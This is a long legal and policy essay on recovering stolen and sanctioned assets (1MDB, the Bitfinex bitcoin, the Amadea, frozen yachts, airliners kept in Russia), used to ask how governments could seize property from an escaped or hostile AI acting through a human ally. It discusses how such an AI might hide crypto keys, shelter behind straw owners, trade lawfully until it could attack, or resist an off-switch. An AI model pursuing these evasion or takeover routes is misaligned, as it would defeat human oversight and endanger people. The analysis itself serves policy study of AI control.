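1Malaysia Development Berhad, or 1MDB, was a Malaysian state investment fund meant to promote economic development. Between 2009 and 2015, officials and their associates allegedly took more than $4.5 billion from it. The financier Low Taek Jho, known as Jho Low, was among those accused. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Over $1 Billion in Misappropriated 1MDB Funds Now Repatriated to Malaysia*, the money paid for homes in Beverly Hills, New York and London, a 300-foot yacht, and art by Monet and Van Gogh. Some went into businesses, including two hotels, the music company EMI and the film company that made *The Wolf of Wall Street*.

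Low became a fugitive, so prosecutors could not wait for a conviction. From 2016 they brought 44 civil forfeiture actions, which led to the seizure of more than $1.7 billion in assets. Many of the cases ended in settlements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement to Recover More Than $700 Million* covers property that Low and his family had acquired. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement to Recover more than $60 Million* covers assets of Riza Aziz, who co-founded Red Granite Pictures. Stolen money had been invested in the company's successful film *The Wolf of Wall Street*, which gave prosecutors something valuable to claim. In 2018 the company agreed to pay $60 million to settle claims over its rights to that film and two others.

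Later settlements covered property in several countries. Low gave up a Paris apartment and works by Warhol and Monet, which had cost about $35 million in total, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The same agreement returned about $67 million in cash and real estate in Hong Kong, Switzerland and Singapore. Another group of settlements covered art, jewellery and other assets, which the department estimated were worth nearly $85 million.

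Frank White Jr. agreed to forfeit $20 million even though he had not known that the money was stolen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Recovers an Additional $20M in Misappropriated 1MDB Funds* reports that tens of millions of dollars went to companies owned by White and others. Because White settled, no court decided whether he could have kept the $20 million.

The yacht, *Equanimity*, lost much of its value between purchase and recovery. Low reportedly paid around $250 million for it, according to DW's *Malaysia selling tycoon's $130 million yacht* (2018). The builder delivered it in 2014, and Low had the use of it until Indonesia seized it in 2018. OCCRP's *Yacht Allegedly Bought With Stolen Cash Returned to Malaysia* (2018) reports that Indonesia handed it over that August at the Malaysian prime minister's request. Malaysia put it up for sale in October and later asked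 for at least $130 million. In April 2019 the casino operator Genting Malaysia bought it for $126 million, about half the original price, according to the South China Morning Post. The attorney general said in SuperyachtNews' *'Equanimity' sold by Malaysian Government for $126 million* that this was the best offer in five months.

Malaysia lost about $124 million because the yacht sold for so little, not counting the cost of looking after it. The price made no difference to Low, who had lost the yacht either way. A low sale price for an AI's servers would likewise make no difference to the AI that had lost them.

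By July 2026 the United States had returned more than $1.37 billion to Malaysia, according to The Star's *1MDB* (2026). That is about 30% of the $4.5 billion. The Justice Department had already put the total at about $1.4 billion in June 2024, so the returns seem to have nearly stopped. Malaysiakini's Tamil edition (2026) reports that more property remains frozen in the United States and elsewhere, but that its value is not yet clear.

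Malaysia had recovered RM31.3 billion in total by October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia faces billions in 1MDB losses even if further recovery efforts succeed* (2026). The American returns make up less than a fifth of that. Much of the rest came from settlements with firms that had worked for 1MDB, such as Goldman Sachs, which arranged some of its bonds. The scandal has cost the government RM51.4 billion in debt, interest and other financing costs, which is RM20.1 billion more than it has recovered. That cost includes RM8.9 billion that the government has yet to pay.

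Further recoveries may still close some of the gap. MalaysiaGazette's *Malaysia kekal tegas dapatkan semula aset 1MDB* (2026) describes a RM4.2 billion claim against the Singaporean bank DBS over five accounts that four companies opened in 2013. But the finance minister told parliament that further recoveries would not make up the whole loss.

### Bitcoin and the missing bank

Bitcoin has no bank that a government can order to stop a payment or freeze an account. Anyone who knows the private key, a secret number, can spend the coins. The network keeps a permanent record of each payment.

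*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that AI agents with cryptocurrency pose a new kind of danger because there may be no practical way to stop or undo a payment they make or a fraudulent scheme they set up on a blockchain. The paper mentions an agent, Lobstar Wilde, that meant to tip someone $100 but accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000, and no administrator could cancel the payment.

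A court can recover the value of a payment without reversing it, by ordering the recipient to pay the money back. If the payment was in cryptocurrency, police can also find the private key and transfer the coins. In two large American cases, the government got control of the coins.

In August 2016 a hacker stole about 119,754 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex, then moved some of them through thousands of transactions to hide where they had come from. In February 2022 US agents seized about 94,000 of the coins, more than three-quarters of the total, by then worth about $3.6 billion. They had found the private keys by decrypting a file in Ilya Lichtenstein's online storage account. Lichtenstein later admitted to the hack, and prosecutors asked the court to return the coins to Bitfinex.

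In October 2025 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn filed a civil forfeiture action against 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. They alleged that the coins came from frauds that the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, ran with forced labour. Its chairman, Chen Zhi, was still at large. He had kept the coins in wallets that no exchange controlled, but the US government already had custody of them when it filed the case. Prosecutors did not explain how the government had obtained them. The court still had to decide who owned the coins, and other people could still claim them.

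These cases show that police can seize cryptocurrency even when no exchange holds it. In the Bitfinex case, though, investigators succeeded because Lichtenstein had kept the keys in a file they could find and decrypt. An AI could split a key between many computers or keep it on a machine that nobody knew about. Marino and Juels also describe AI agents that run on decentralised networks, with no single operator to question.

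Authorities have more control when a cryptocurrency user depends on a company. Exchanges and firms that hold customers' keys can block withdrawals. Companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens usually tied to the dollar, can freeze those tokens. Marino and Juels point out that users can avoid some of these controls by choosing poorly regulated firms or using services that disguise where payments come from.

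Cryptocurrency therefore protects an AI's savings more than its purchases. Police might never find the key to an AI's bitcoin, but if the AI spends the bitcoin on a warehouse full of servers, they can seize the warehouse as easily as if it had paid by bank transfer. This is almost the reverse of the original objection, that money is safe once its owner has spent it.

### How much criminal money governments take

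Most criminals keep most of their proceeds. *Does Crime Still Pay?*, a 2016 survey by the EU police agency Europol, estimated that EU countries seized or froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and permanently confiscated 1.1%. The European Commission was still relying on similar figures when it proposed a new law in 2022. More recently, the FATF found that countries confiscate only a small percentage of criminal proceeds, which suggests that the problem extends beyond Europe.

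Countries had seized about €2.4 billion a year and confiscated about €1.2 billion. Europol divided each sum by €110 billion, an estimate of the yearly revenue of illegal markets in the EU.

The €110 billion is the less reliable figure, because nobody records how much people spend on illegal drugs or counterfeit goods. Criminals also spend much of their revenue on supplies and wages, so not all of it could have been confiscated from them. Some countries also kept poor records of what they confiscated. The true confiscation rate could easily be two or three times the estimate, but it would still be very low.

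Recovery can be much higher in famous cases with huge sums at stake. The United States alone has returned about 30% of what disappeared from 1MDB, and Picard recovered an even larger share in the Madoff case. A government that believed an AI was dangerous would presumably try at least as hard, but it would first have to know that the AI was buying things.

### The new European rules

The EU has tried to raise its confiscation rate with Directive 2024/1260, which gave member states until 23 November 2026 to change their national laws. One of its aims is to stop criminals from keeping property in other people's names.

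Under the directive, courts must be able to confiscate property that a suspect has passed to someone who knew, or should have known, that the purpose was to avoid confiscation. Judges can consider whether the recipient paid far less than the property was worth, or whether the suspect stayed in control of it. Elizabethan judges looked for similar signs in *Twyne's Case*. If an ally accused of fraud sold the AI's warehouse to a brother for a tenth of its value and the servers kept running, both signs would be present, but a court could not confiscate the warehouse from an honest buyer who had paid full price.

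The directive also provides for confiscation without a conviction, but on narrower terms than American civil forfeiture. The main provision applies when prosecutors have begun a case but cannot finish it because the suspect has died, fallen ill or fled, or because the limitation period has expired. A court must also be satisfied that the case could otherwise have led to a conviction. These conditions would cover a fugitive like Low but not an AI with no human accomplice, so prosecutors would need another power under national law to take the AI's warehouse.

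## When the money was honestly earned

If an AI earned its money lawfully, paid its debts and bought things openly, there might be no legal ground for taking its property, because clawback depends on unpaid creditors and ordinary forfeiture depends on a crime.

Suppose the ally's company earned its $100 million by writing software, paid its taxes and owes nobody anything. Even evidence that the AI intends to attack people one day might not give prosecutors a case, because planning alone is rarely a crime. A conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and an attempt requires a substantial step towards the offence.

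### Why an AI might keep to the law

Some people expect AIs to earn their money honestly. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett imagines an AI, about as capable as a person, that wants only to produce as many paperclips as possible. Theft or fraud could get it switched off, and then it would produce none. If it can own property and trade, it does better by making or buying paperclips openly. Barnett makes an exception for AIs that value theft for its own sake, but expects them to be rare.

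A critic replied in the comments that an AI which gains from owning property could gain even more by also committing crimes it might get away with. His example is an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. Even if it loses everything when caught, its expected wealth is 1.2 times what it had. The threat of losing their property would deter such AIs only if courts caught more than half of them.

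Barnett's argument is stronger for crimes that are easy to detect. It also gives no way to tell a peaceful AI from one that is saving up for an attack, since both would earn their money lawfully in the meantime.

### Claims by people harmed later

Anyone the AI harms can become a creditor. If a court awards damages against the company and the company doesn't pay, enforcement officers can sell the warehouse, even if the company bought it with honestly earned money.

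Victims can sometimes also recover gifts that the company made before it harmed them. Under the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, such later creditors can recover a gift if the company intended to defraud creditors, or if the gift left it with too little capital for its business. Only people who were already creditors when the company made the gift can rely on the simpler ground of insolvency.

Suppose the company has $60 million and no debts in 2027. It gives $50 million to the ally's relatives and uses the other $10 million to run a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. In 2029 a leak causes $80 million of harm. The company was solvent when it made the gift, but the victims could argue that $10 million was far too little for such a risky business. If it had opened a bakery instead, that argument would probably fail. If the leak had happened in 2032, the usual four-year look-back period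 would have expired.

Victims may also struggle to stop the company spending its money while they sue. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges generally cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets just because the defendant may later owe damages. State laws allow such freezes in some cases, and English judges have broader power to order them.

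Damages also come too late for the worst harms. Salib and Goldstein point out that if an AI broke a contract not to destroy humanity, no courts would be left to hear the lawsuit.

### Property used for crime or terrorism

Honestly earned property can become forfeitable if its owner uses it to commit a crime. The federal computer-crime statute, for example, lets the government take equipment that someone used to break into other people's computers. The statute covers only personal property, so the government could take servers but would need another statute to take the warehouse that housed them. Money-laundering law also allows forfeiture of honestly earned money that someone sends into or out of the United States to promote certain crimes.

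The Constitution limits how much the government can take. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller had failed to declare $357,144 that he was taking abroad to repay a lawful debt. The Supreme Court held that forfeiting all of it would be grossly disproportionate to the offence.

Terrorism law goes much further. Section 981(a)(1)(G) of *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure* in the U.S. Code covers "all assets, foreign or domestic" of any individual, entity or organisation engaged in planning or carrying out a federal crime of terrorism against the United States, its residents or their property. The government doesn't have to trace the assets to the crime or show that anyone used them for it. If the ally's company were planning such a crime, it could lose the warehouse, its savings and any shares it owned, including what it had earned honestly.

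However, a federal crime of terrorism has a narrow definition. The offence must be on a statutory list, which includes the use of biological weapons and some attacks on computers. It must also be calculated to influence a government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against one. An AI that threatened a biological attack to keep the police away from its headquarters would probably meet this test, but one that secretly killed people to get their land might not.

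The government would also have to show who was planning the attack. An ally who knew nothing about it could argue that the company had planned nothing and that an AI is not an "individual, entity, or organization". The second argument is doubtful because "entity" is a broad word, but a judge might hesitate to apply it to software with no legal existence of its own.

### Enemy property in wartime

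In wartime a government can take enemy property without proving that its owner did anything wrong. In American law this is done by vesting, in which an official signs an order that transfers ownership to the government. Congress created the office of Alien Property Custodian for this purpose in 1917.

By late 1918 the custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, was managing almost 30,000 trusts worth about half a billion dollars. He estimated that another 9,000, worth $300 million, awaited valuation. His office sold the American business of the German drug company Bayer for $5.3 million. The Supreme Court held in *Stoehr v. Wallace* (1921) that the government could seize property first and let courts decide later whether it belonged to an enemy, provided that owners who weren't enemies could sue to get it back. In 1928 Congress agreed to give German owners back most of the property the government still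 held, initially 80%.

After the Second World War, Congress decided not to return vested German and Japanese property and used the proceeds to pay war claims. But disputes over who owned the property could last for decades. In 1942 the government vested most of the shares in General Aniline & Film, a chemicals and film manufacturer, because it believed that the German company IG Farben controlled them through a Swiss firm. The Swiss firm fought this in court. The government sold the shares in 1965, 23 years after vesting them, for about $329 million and divided the proceeds with the Swiss firm under a settlement.

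That order of events would suit a government trying to disarm an AI, because it could switch off the servers first and argue about ownership later. But the statutes were written for foreign enemies. The 1917 act defines an enemy mainly by residence in enemy territory or connection to an enemy government. A power Congress added in 2001 lets the president confiscate the property of foreign people, organisations or countries that have attacked the United States or taken part in hostilities against it. President George W. Bush used it in 2003 to take about $1.7 billion from the Iraqi government. Neither law clearly covers an American company that an AI runs for an American ally.

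### Taking the warehouse and paying for it

Congress could pass a new law that covered such a company, and the president would probably need one. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

The Constitution forbids Congress from punishing a named person or company by statute, so a court might strike down a law that confiscated one company's warehouse because its owner was dangerous. A general rule, such as a ban on AIs controlling large data centres without a licence, would be more likely to survive.

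The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Compensation is normally the market value, so the ally's company might receive $40 million for its warehouse and servers. Under a 1931 statute, a federal agency that already has authority to acquire a property can become its owner before the price is settled, by filing a declaration in court and depositing its estimate of the value.

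Even if the government paid full compensation, a compulsory purchase would largely undo what the AI had achieved by spending, because it would turn the warehouse back into money in a bank. The government would still need a legal ground to freeze that money, but sellers who now knew about the AI could refuse to accept its money.

The government doesn't always have to pay. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that spread a disease to nearby apple orchards, without compensation. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), it denied compensation for oil facilities in Manila that the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. An order to shut down dangerous servers would be easier to defend on these grounds than an order to hand them to a government agency for its own use.

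### Who owns what an AI controls

An AI cannot own anything under current law, because it is not a legal person. Salib and Goldstein describe AI systems as the property of the companies that create them. An AI cannot make an enforceable contract, and its owner can take whatever it earns.

The answer is less clear for an AI that has escaped its developer. If it works through the ally's company, the company owns the warehouse, and the ally owns the company. If the AI holds bitcoin with no human involved, the coins may have no obvious owner. The developer might claim them because its software earned them, and a state might treat them as unclaimed property. The AI could not go to court to object to either.

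But the company can object, and it has the same property rights as any other company. The AI therefore benefits from the ally's rights as long as the ally cooperates. An ally who changed sides could have the servers switched off without a court order.

Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that companies run by AIs pose no special difficulty, since the state creates companies and can dissolve them. But dissolving a company does not by itself entitle the state to the company's property. When an ordinary company dissolves, it pays its creditors and its owners receive the rest. The warehouse would normally pass to the ally, with the servers still running, unless the state had another ground for taking it.

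### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

A public registry would record each A-corp and its human owners. The AI managing an A-corp would hold a secret digital key, and the law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if the AI had signed it with that key. This AI could give other AIs limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. Banks and sellers would check these permissions against the registry before dealing with an AI. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AIs to use A-corps for significant transactions, and that sellers who fail to check could share liability for any harm.

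Courts could use the A-corp's property to influence the AIs inside it. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and a court can take some of those resources if the A-corp injures someone or breaks a contract. Its managers therefore have a reason to obey the law, even if they don't value obedience, and to keep the key away from AIs with other goals. If seventeen copies of a model all depend on the A-corp, a court could fine it without deciding whether they are one agent or seventeen.

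The proposal would make it harder to hide an AI behind a human ally. It would also make wealth easier to trace, since every signed payment would lead back to a registered company. But it only partly solves the problem of honest earnings. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that an AI might behave well until it was rich enough to turn on people. They answer that the A-corp's wealth would be visible to legal authorities, who could confiscate it and "extinguish misaligned A-corps". They also expect other A-corps that profit from trade to help defend the legal order. However, a court would have no reason to confiscate the wealth of an A-corp that had followed every rule, whatever its managers were planning.

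The threat of confiscation also works best on an AI that expects to need its property for a long time. An AI that expected to overthrow the courts before they could rule against it would have little reason to fear a judgment.

### Property rights as a way to avoid conflict

A government could close the gap by giving itself the power to confiscate anything an AI controls, whether or not the AI has done wrong. Salib and Goldstein argue that this power is part of the danger. If people can switch an AI off or take its earnings whenever they like, it has little to gain from obeying the law. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them or damage their property.

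Their argument uses a simple game in which each side chooses whether to attack the other. The numbers are illustrative measures of how well each side does.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. But if each side gains 3 from every exchange and they keep trading, each has more than 5,000 after 1,667 exchanges, which is more than it could have won by attacking. A promise not to fight would be unenforceable, but courts can enforce contracts for vaccines or computing power. An AI also needs property rights, because it gains nothing from a contract if someone can take the proceeds.

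The result depends on both sides being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed for trade to be the better choice. That holds only for very small discounts. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total from trade never exceeds 3,000, while a surprise attack still yields 5,000. The discount would have to be below 0.06% per exchange for trade to yield more. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within a year might well discount later exchanges by more than that.

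Even with patient players, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because neither side wants to be the only one that holds back. Trade also has to stay worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein think that people could remain useful to much more capable AIs by doing work that isn't worth the AIs' time, but they accept that this might not last.

The main objection is that the same rights would protect a hostile owner. An AI could trade peacefully, buy computing power, weapons and influence, and attack once it could win with few losses. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, an AI strong enough to be a threat would attack anyway if it had no rights, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. That delay could be dangerous if the AI used it to become unbeatable.

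They would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from investing in weapons or political influence, and could require them to report how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a breach had moved the AI towards uncontrollable power, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. This is the most promising answer to the problem of honest earnings, because it would give courts grounds to act before any harm occurred. Regulators would still have to discover the breach in time.

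Salib and Goldstein also consider whether society might find it hard to withdraw rights once AIs had them. They expect people to override the rights quickly if AIs did something frightening enough. That is reassuring about the hostile AI, but it weakens the case for rights, because a peaceful AI might worry about losing its property because of what another AI had done.

A hostile AI's legal protection would depend on which rights it had. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights and the computing power they need to exist, with rights as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. A court that took this literally might be unable to order the forfeiture of an AI's servers even after an attack. Alexander and Simon, however, argue that even an AI with a fundamental right to exist could be subject to a compulsory off-switch, as long as its weights and state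 were saved, much as the law allows quarantine and detention before trial. Ordinary property rights would protect the servers less than either proposal might suggest, since governments can take even people's houses through forfeiture or compulsory purchase.

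## Seizing yachts and aircraft

A forfeiture order changes who owns a yacht or an aircraft, but somebody still has to take physical control of it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments and companies tried to seize hundreds of yachts and airliners. They generally knew where these were, but their success depended much more on who controlled the port or airfield.

### The steps of a seizure

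Taking a large object in another country and turning it into money usually involves six steps:

1. Investigators find it. Large ships and airliners broadcast their positions, but a crew can switch off the transponder or send false coordinates.
2. They find an authority that is willing to act where the object is. In March 2022 Italy seized the Lady M, a $27 million yacht that it attributed to the steel magnate Alexei Mordashov. His $500 million yacht, the Nord, was at anchor in the Seychelles, where American and EU sanctions did not apply, as Fortune (2022) reported.
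3. A court or ministry there makes an order. The owner may appeal, and the object may leave in the meantime unless a judge stops it.
4. Officers take custody. They need a crew, fuel, insurance and somewhere to keep the object.
5. A court decides who owns it. This can take years, because rich people often hold yachts through chains of companies and trusts.
6. The government sells it. Buyers offer less if the object has deteriorated or a former owner is threatening to sue them.

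A government that only wants to keep someone from using a yacht can stop after the fourth step. The last two steps matter to people who hope to be paid from the proceeds.

### Seven weeks in Fiji

The Amadea, a 106-metre yacht with a helipad and a swimming pool, went through all six. US officials believed it belonged to Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian businessman and politician whom OFAC had sanctioned in 2018. By 12 April 2022 it was in port at Lautoka, Fiji.

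According to *Millemarin Investments Ltd v The Director of Public Prosecutions* (Gates and Keith, 2023), on 13 April an American magistrate judge issued a warrant to seize the yacht, and the US Justice Department asked Fiji for help under a United Nations convention against organised crime. Six days later, Fiji's public prosecutor asked the High Court to register the warrant, which would let Fiji enforce it like a local order. The prosecutor also obtained an injunction that day to keep the yacht in Fijian waters.

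The registered owner was Millemarin Investments, a company in the British Virgin Islands. It told the court that the yacht really belonged to Eduard Khudainatov, a former head of the Russian oil company Rosneft, who was not under sanctions. The High Court registered the warrant on 3 May without deciding who owned the yacht, and the Court of Appeal agreed on 27 May that Fiji's courts should not review the basis of a foreign order. The Supreme Court then paused enforcement for a few days. It lifted the pause on the afternoon of 7 June, the prosecutor's office said (ODPP, *Stay lifted; Amadea to leave Fiji*, 2022). US officials sailed the yacht away the same day (Fortune, 2022).

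Fiji had its own reasons for wanting the Amadea to leave. The prosecutor complained that the yacht was costing the government $83,000 a day and blocking traffic at the wharf (Kumar, 2022, *Keeping Amadea in Fiji is costing Govt $1m a week*). At that rate, the seven weeks between the injunction and the yacht's departure would have cost about $4 million.

Millemarin continued its appeal after the yacht had left. By the time the Supreme Court heard the appeal in April 2023, Fijian judges could do little for the company even if it won, as Gates and Keith acknowledged. The court heard the case anyway because the legal question might come up again, and dismissed the appeal (Fiji Sun's *Court Dismisses Appeal Against DPP* (2023)).

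### The owner on paper

The Amadea reached San Diego in late June 2022 (Northam, 2024, *Trying to sell Russian oligarch's seized luxury assets is running into trouble*). The US government waited until October 2023 to file a forfeiture case. It alleged that Kerimov, or people acting for him, had spent more than $1 million on running the yacht and sent the money through American banks, in breach of sanctions. The case therefore did not depend on how Kerimov had made his fortune. If OFAC sanctioned an AI's company, its later payments for electricity and repairs might expose its property to a similar claim, even if it had bought everything with honest earnings.

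No court fully tested that theory, because the only people who contested the forfeiture lacked standing. Federal judge Ho reviewed the evidence about ownership in *United States of America v. The M/Y Amadea* in March 2025. On 14 September 2021, Millemarin had agreed to sell the yacht for €225 million to Errigal Marine, a Cayman Islands company formed six days earlier. Errigal paid in full by the end of October. It got the use of the yacht and had to cover the running costs, but Millemarin remained the registered owner. From then on, only Kerimov's family used the yacht.

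Khudainatov claimed in a written statement that the parties had cancelled this sale. But he failed to appear three times when the government's lawyers were due to question him under oath. Once, he reported a medical emergency at three in the morning on the day the lawyers were to travel to meet him. Ho excluded the statement because nobody had been able to cross-examine him on it. After a four-day hearing, Ho found that Khudainatov and Millemarin were "straw owners", who held the title for somebody else and would lose nothing if the government took the yacht. Nobody else claimed it, so the government won by default.

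In June 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that result in *United States v. The M/Y Amadea* (2026). The judges did not need to decide whether Kerimov was the real owner. An ally who only held title to an AI's warehouse would be in much the same position as Khudainatov, while one who ran a real business there would have a stronger claim.

### What the Amadea cost to keep

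*United States of America v. The M/Y Amadea* (Ho, 2024) put the cost of keeping the yacht in San Diego at $743,750 a month or more. The Maritime Executive (2024) breaks down this cost except for the exact insurance figure, which comes from the judge's total of $1.725 million a year.

| Item | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Crew | $360,000 |
| Fuel for the generators | $75,000 |
| Maintenance and other expenses | $165,000 |
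| Insurance | $143,750 |
| Total | $743,750 |

The Fijian courts had seen evidence that the yacht normally cost between $25 million and $30 million a year to run, about three times this amount.

In February 2024 the government asked to sell the yacht before the court had settled who owned it. The rules allow an early sale if the expense of keeping a property is excessive, or disproportionate to its value. Judge Ho refused in June, ruling that "excessive" meant more than was usual for similar property and that the government had not shown that the Amadea cost more to keep than other yachts of its size. This reading is fair to an owner who may still win, but taxpayers lose most on the kinds of property that are always expensive to keep. The yacht was auctioned fifteen months after the ruling, and by then upkeep at the same rate had cost another $11 million.

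The government invited sealed bids by 10 September 2025. Khudainatov's lawyer had tried to deter buyers by warning of years of litigation outside the United States, according to SuperyachtNews' *US government sells sanctioned Amadea*. Abbas Sajwani, a member of a Dubai property family, bought the yacht for $187 million. The government kept the price secret at first, but CNBC later found it in an official document, according to ПРАЙМ's *Возможная яхта бизнесмена Керимова ушла с молотка за 187 миллионов долларов* (2026).

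Hessoun (2026), in *Yachts russes saisis*, puts American spending on upkeep at $36 million, or 19% of the sale price. Three years and three months at the monthly rate would come to only $29 million. Dry-docking in March 2024 probably explains part of the difference. The sale price minus upkeep is $151 million, about half the yacht's prewar value. Malaysia got a similar fraction of the original price for the Equanimity.

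Nearly three and a half years passed between the American warrant and the auction, but Kerimov's family lost the use of the yacht within a week of the warrant, when the Fijian judge ordered it to stay in port.

### Frozen in European ports

Most of the Russian yachts that Western governments stopped in 2022 had still not been forfeited when Forbes investigated them four years later. According to a Chinese translation of its findings, 虎嗅网's *扣押俄寡头的游艇，如今美国纳税人却要为这笔烂账买单* (2026), eleven governments froze or seized at least twenty yachts, then worth about $4.3 billion, but had secured the forfeiture of only four. Forbes estimated the total cost of upkeep at $390 million, or 9% of the yachts' original value. It could confirm just over $100 million of this, for five yachts, and modelled the rest with a market data company.

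If a government freezes a yacht under sanctions but can't prove the crime that forfeiture normally requires, it may have to look after someone else's property indefinitely.

Italy has the largest bill, nearly $100 million for four yachts. The best known is Sailing Yacht A, a 143-metre, three-masted vessel that belongs to the Russian billionaire Andrey Melnichenko. It has been off Trieste since March 2022. In November 2026 the Italian authorities were moving it to another port so it could use shore electricity, according to *Fed up with seeing the seized Sailing Yacht A* (Chakravarty, 2026). Until then its generators had been burning thousands of gallons of diesel a day.

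The Scheherazade, which the late Alexei Navalny's foundation says belongs to Vladimir Putin, has been in a shipyard at Marina di Carrara since May 2022, costing Italy about $15 million. The yacht's presence was one reason the boatbuilder Azimut Benetti stopped bidding for the company that owns the shipyard, according to a Reuters report summarised in BlackSeaNews' *Арештована «яхта Путіна» завадила угоді з продажу італійської суднобудівної компанії*.

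A court can also end a freeze. The Dilbar, a $600 million yacht, was in a German shipyard for a refit when the war began and stayed there. The authorities linked it to the metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov. In 2026 a German court ruled that EU sanctions no longer applied to the yacht, because there was too little evidence that Usmanov controlled the trust that owned it (The Moscow Times' *German Court Rules EU Sanctions No Longer Apply to Superyacht* (2026)). Doubt about the real owner favoured the trust in this case, whereas the Amadea's paper owners lost because they could not prove they had a real stake in the yacht.

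A yacht decays quickly if nobody pays for its upkeep. The Luminosity has been in Montenegro since March 2022. Its owner's crew left, and the government's replacement crew, who also went unpaid, carried off the televisions and the dining table, according to a yacht broker quoted by 虎嗅网. The yacht was worth $275 million before the war and has since lost more than half its value. Cases can also stall when the United States is involved. Spanish police and US agents seized the $90 million yacht Tango in Palma in April 2022. The United States has spent about $14 million on it, and it was still there in August 2026.

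Two yachts sold sooner because a lender and a government could force a sale by other means. JPMorgan had lent $21 million against the Axioma, whose owner came under sanctions in March 2022. The sanctions put the loan in default. As a mortgage lender, the bank could force a sale without proving a crime, and it auctioned the yacht in Gibraltar five months later for $37.5 million, not far below its $42 million valuation. In March 2023, Antigua and Barbuda passed a law that let its government sell vessels that endangered the port. The government sold the Alfa Nero, whose sewage system had failed in harbour, for $40 million the following year. Upkeep had cost $9 million, or 23% of the price.

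In March 2022, the British government detained the Phi, a yacht worth about £38 million, at Canary Wharf in London. Its owner, the Russian businessman Sergei Naumenko, held it through a company and was not under sanctions. British regulations allow the transport secretary to detain a ship if its owner is "connected with Russia", for example by living there. Naumenko argued that the detention violated his right to property. The UK Supreme Court rejected his appeal in July 2025, when the yacht had been in the dock for more than three years. It accepted that the detention interfered with his rights but considered this proportionate to the aim of putting pressure on Russia, an area in which courts give ministers considerable latitude.

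The Phi ruling suggests one way to deal with an AI that has broken no law. A government could make a general rule covering a whole category of owners, and hold their property without taking ownership of it. It might not need to prove that the AI, or the company it works through, had committed a crime. A court would still have to accept that the danger justified this, and the British judges' reasoning about a pleasure yacht and a war might not extend to AI.

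These freezes have worked better at disarming someone than their reputation suggests. Melnichenko has not sailed on his yacht for more than four years. But servers can keep running under a freeze, whereas a yacht stuck in port is useless to its owner.

### Airliners their owners could see but not reach

The aircraft that stayed in Russia are the strongest evidence that finding property may not help to recover it. Before the invasion, Russian airlines leased more than five hundred aircraft from foreign companies, many of them based in Ireland. EU sanctions gave the leasing companies until 28 March 2022 to end the leases, so the companies cancelled them and asked for the aircraft back. Russia banned the export of the aircraft on 10 March, and a few days later passed a law that let airlines add foreign-owned aircraft to the Russian register. About four hundred of the aircraft, worth roughly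 $10 billion, stayed in the country.

The owners had a very strong legal position. They had the title documents, so unlike the US government with the Amadea, they did not have to prove who was behind a shell company. Their contracts allowed them to repossess the aircraft, and Russia had joined the Cape Town Convention, a treaty meant to make repossession easier. They could also follow many of the flights on public tracking websites. But they could not get a crew into a Russian airport to fly an aircraft out, because the Russian state controlled the airports and wanted its airlines to keep the aircraft.

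Leasing companies recovered some aircraft that were outside Russia in the first weeks. AerCap, the largest, got back 22 and lost more than 110. After that, Russian airlines mostly flew the remaining aircraft within Russia or to countries that seemed unlikely to detain them.

In June 2022 a Sri Lankan court barred an Aeroflot airliner from leaving Colombo because of a claim by its Irish lessor. Russia protested, and Aeroflot suspended its flights to Sri Lanka, which badly needed tourists during an economic crisis. Within days the court suspended its order and the aircraft flew back to Moscow. The lessor had obtained a court order, but the Sri Lankan government had more to lose by keeping the aircraft than by letting it go.

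The lessors then claimed on their insurance. Most had "all-risks" cover for ordinary losses and separate war-risk cover that included seizure by a government. Each group of insurers argued that the other should pay, or that the aircraft were not lost at all. In June 2025 Mr Justice Butcher, a High Court judge in London, ruled in favour of AerCap and five other lessors, whose claims came to more than $4 billion. He held that they had lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when Russia banned their export, and that the war-risk insurers were liable. AerCap's share was only about $1 billion, because its war-risk cover had a lower limit than its all-risks cover.

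Settlements brought in more money, both before and after the trial. In 2023, for example, AerCap received $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 aircraft and five spare engines that Aeroflot and a subsidiary had leased. Such settlements also gave the Russian side ownership of the aircraft, which made the seizure something like a forced sale.

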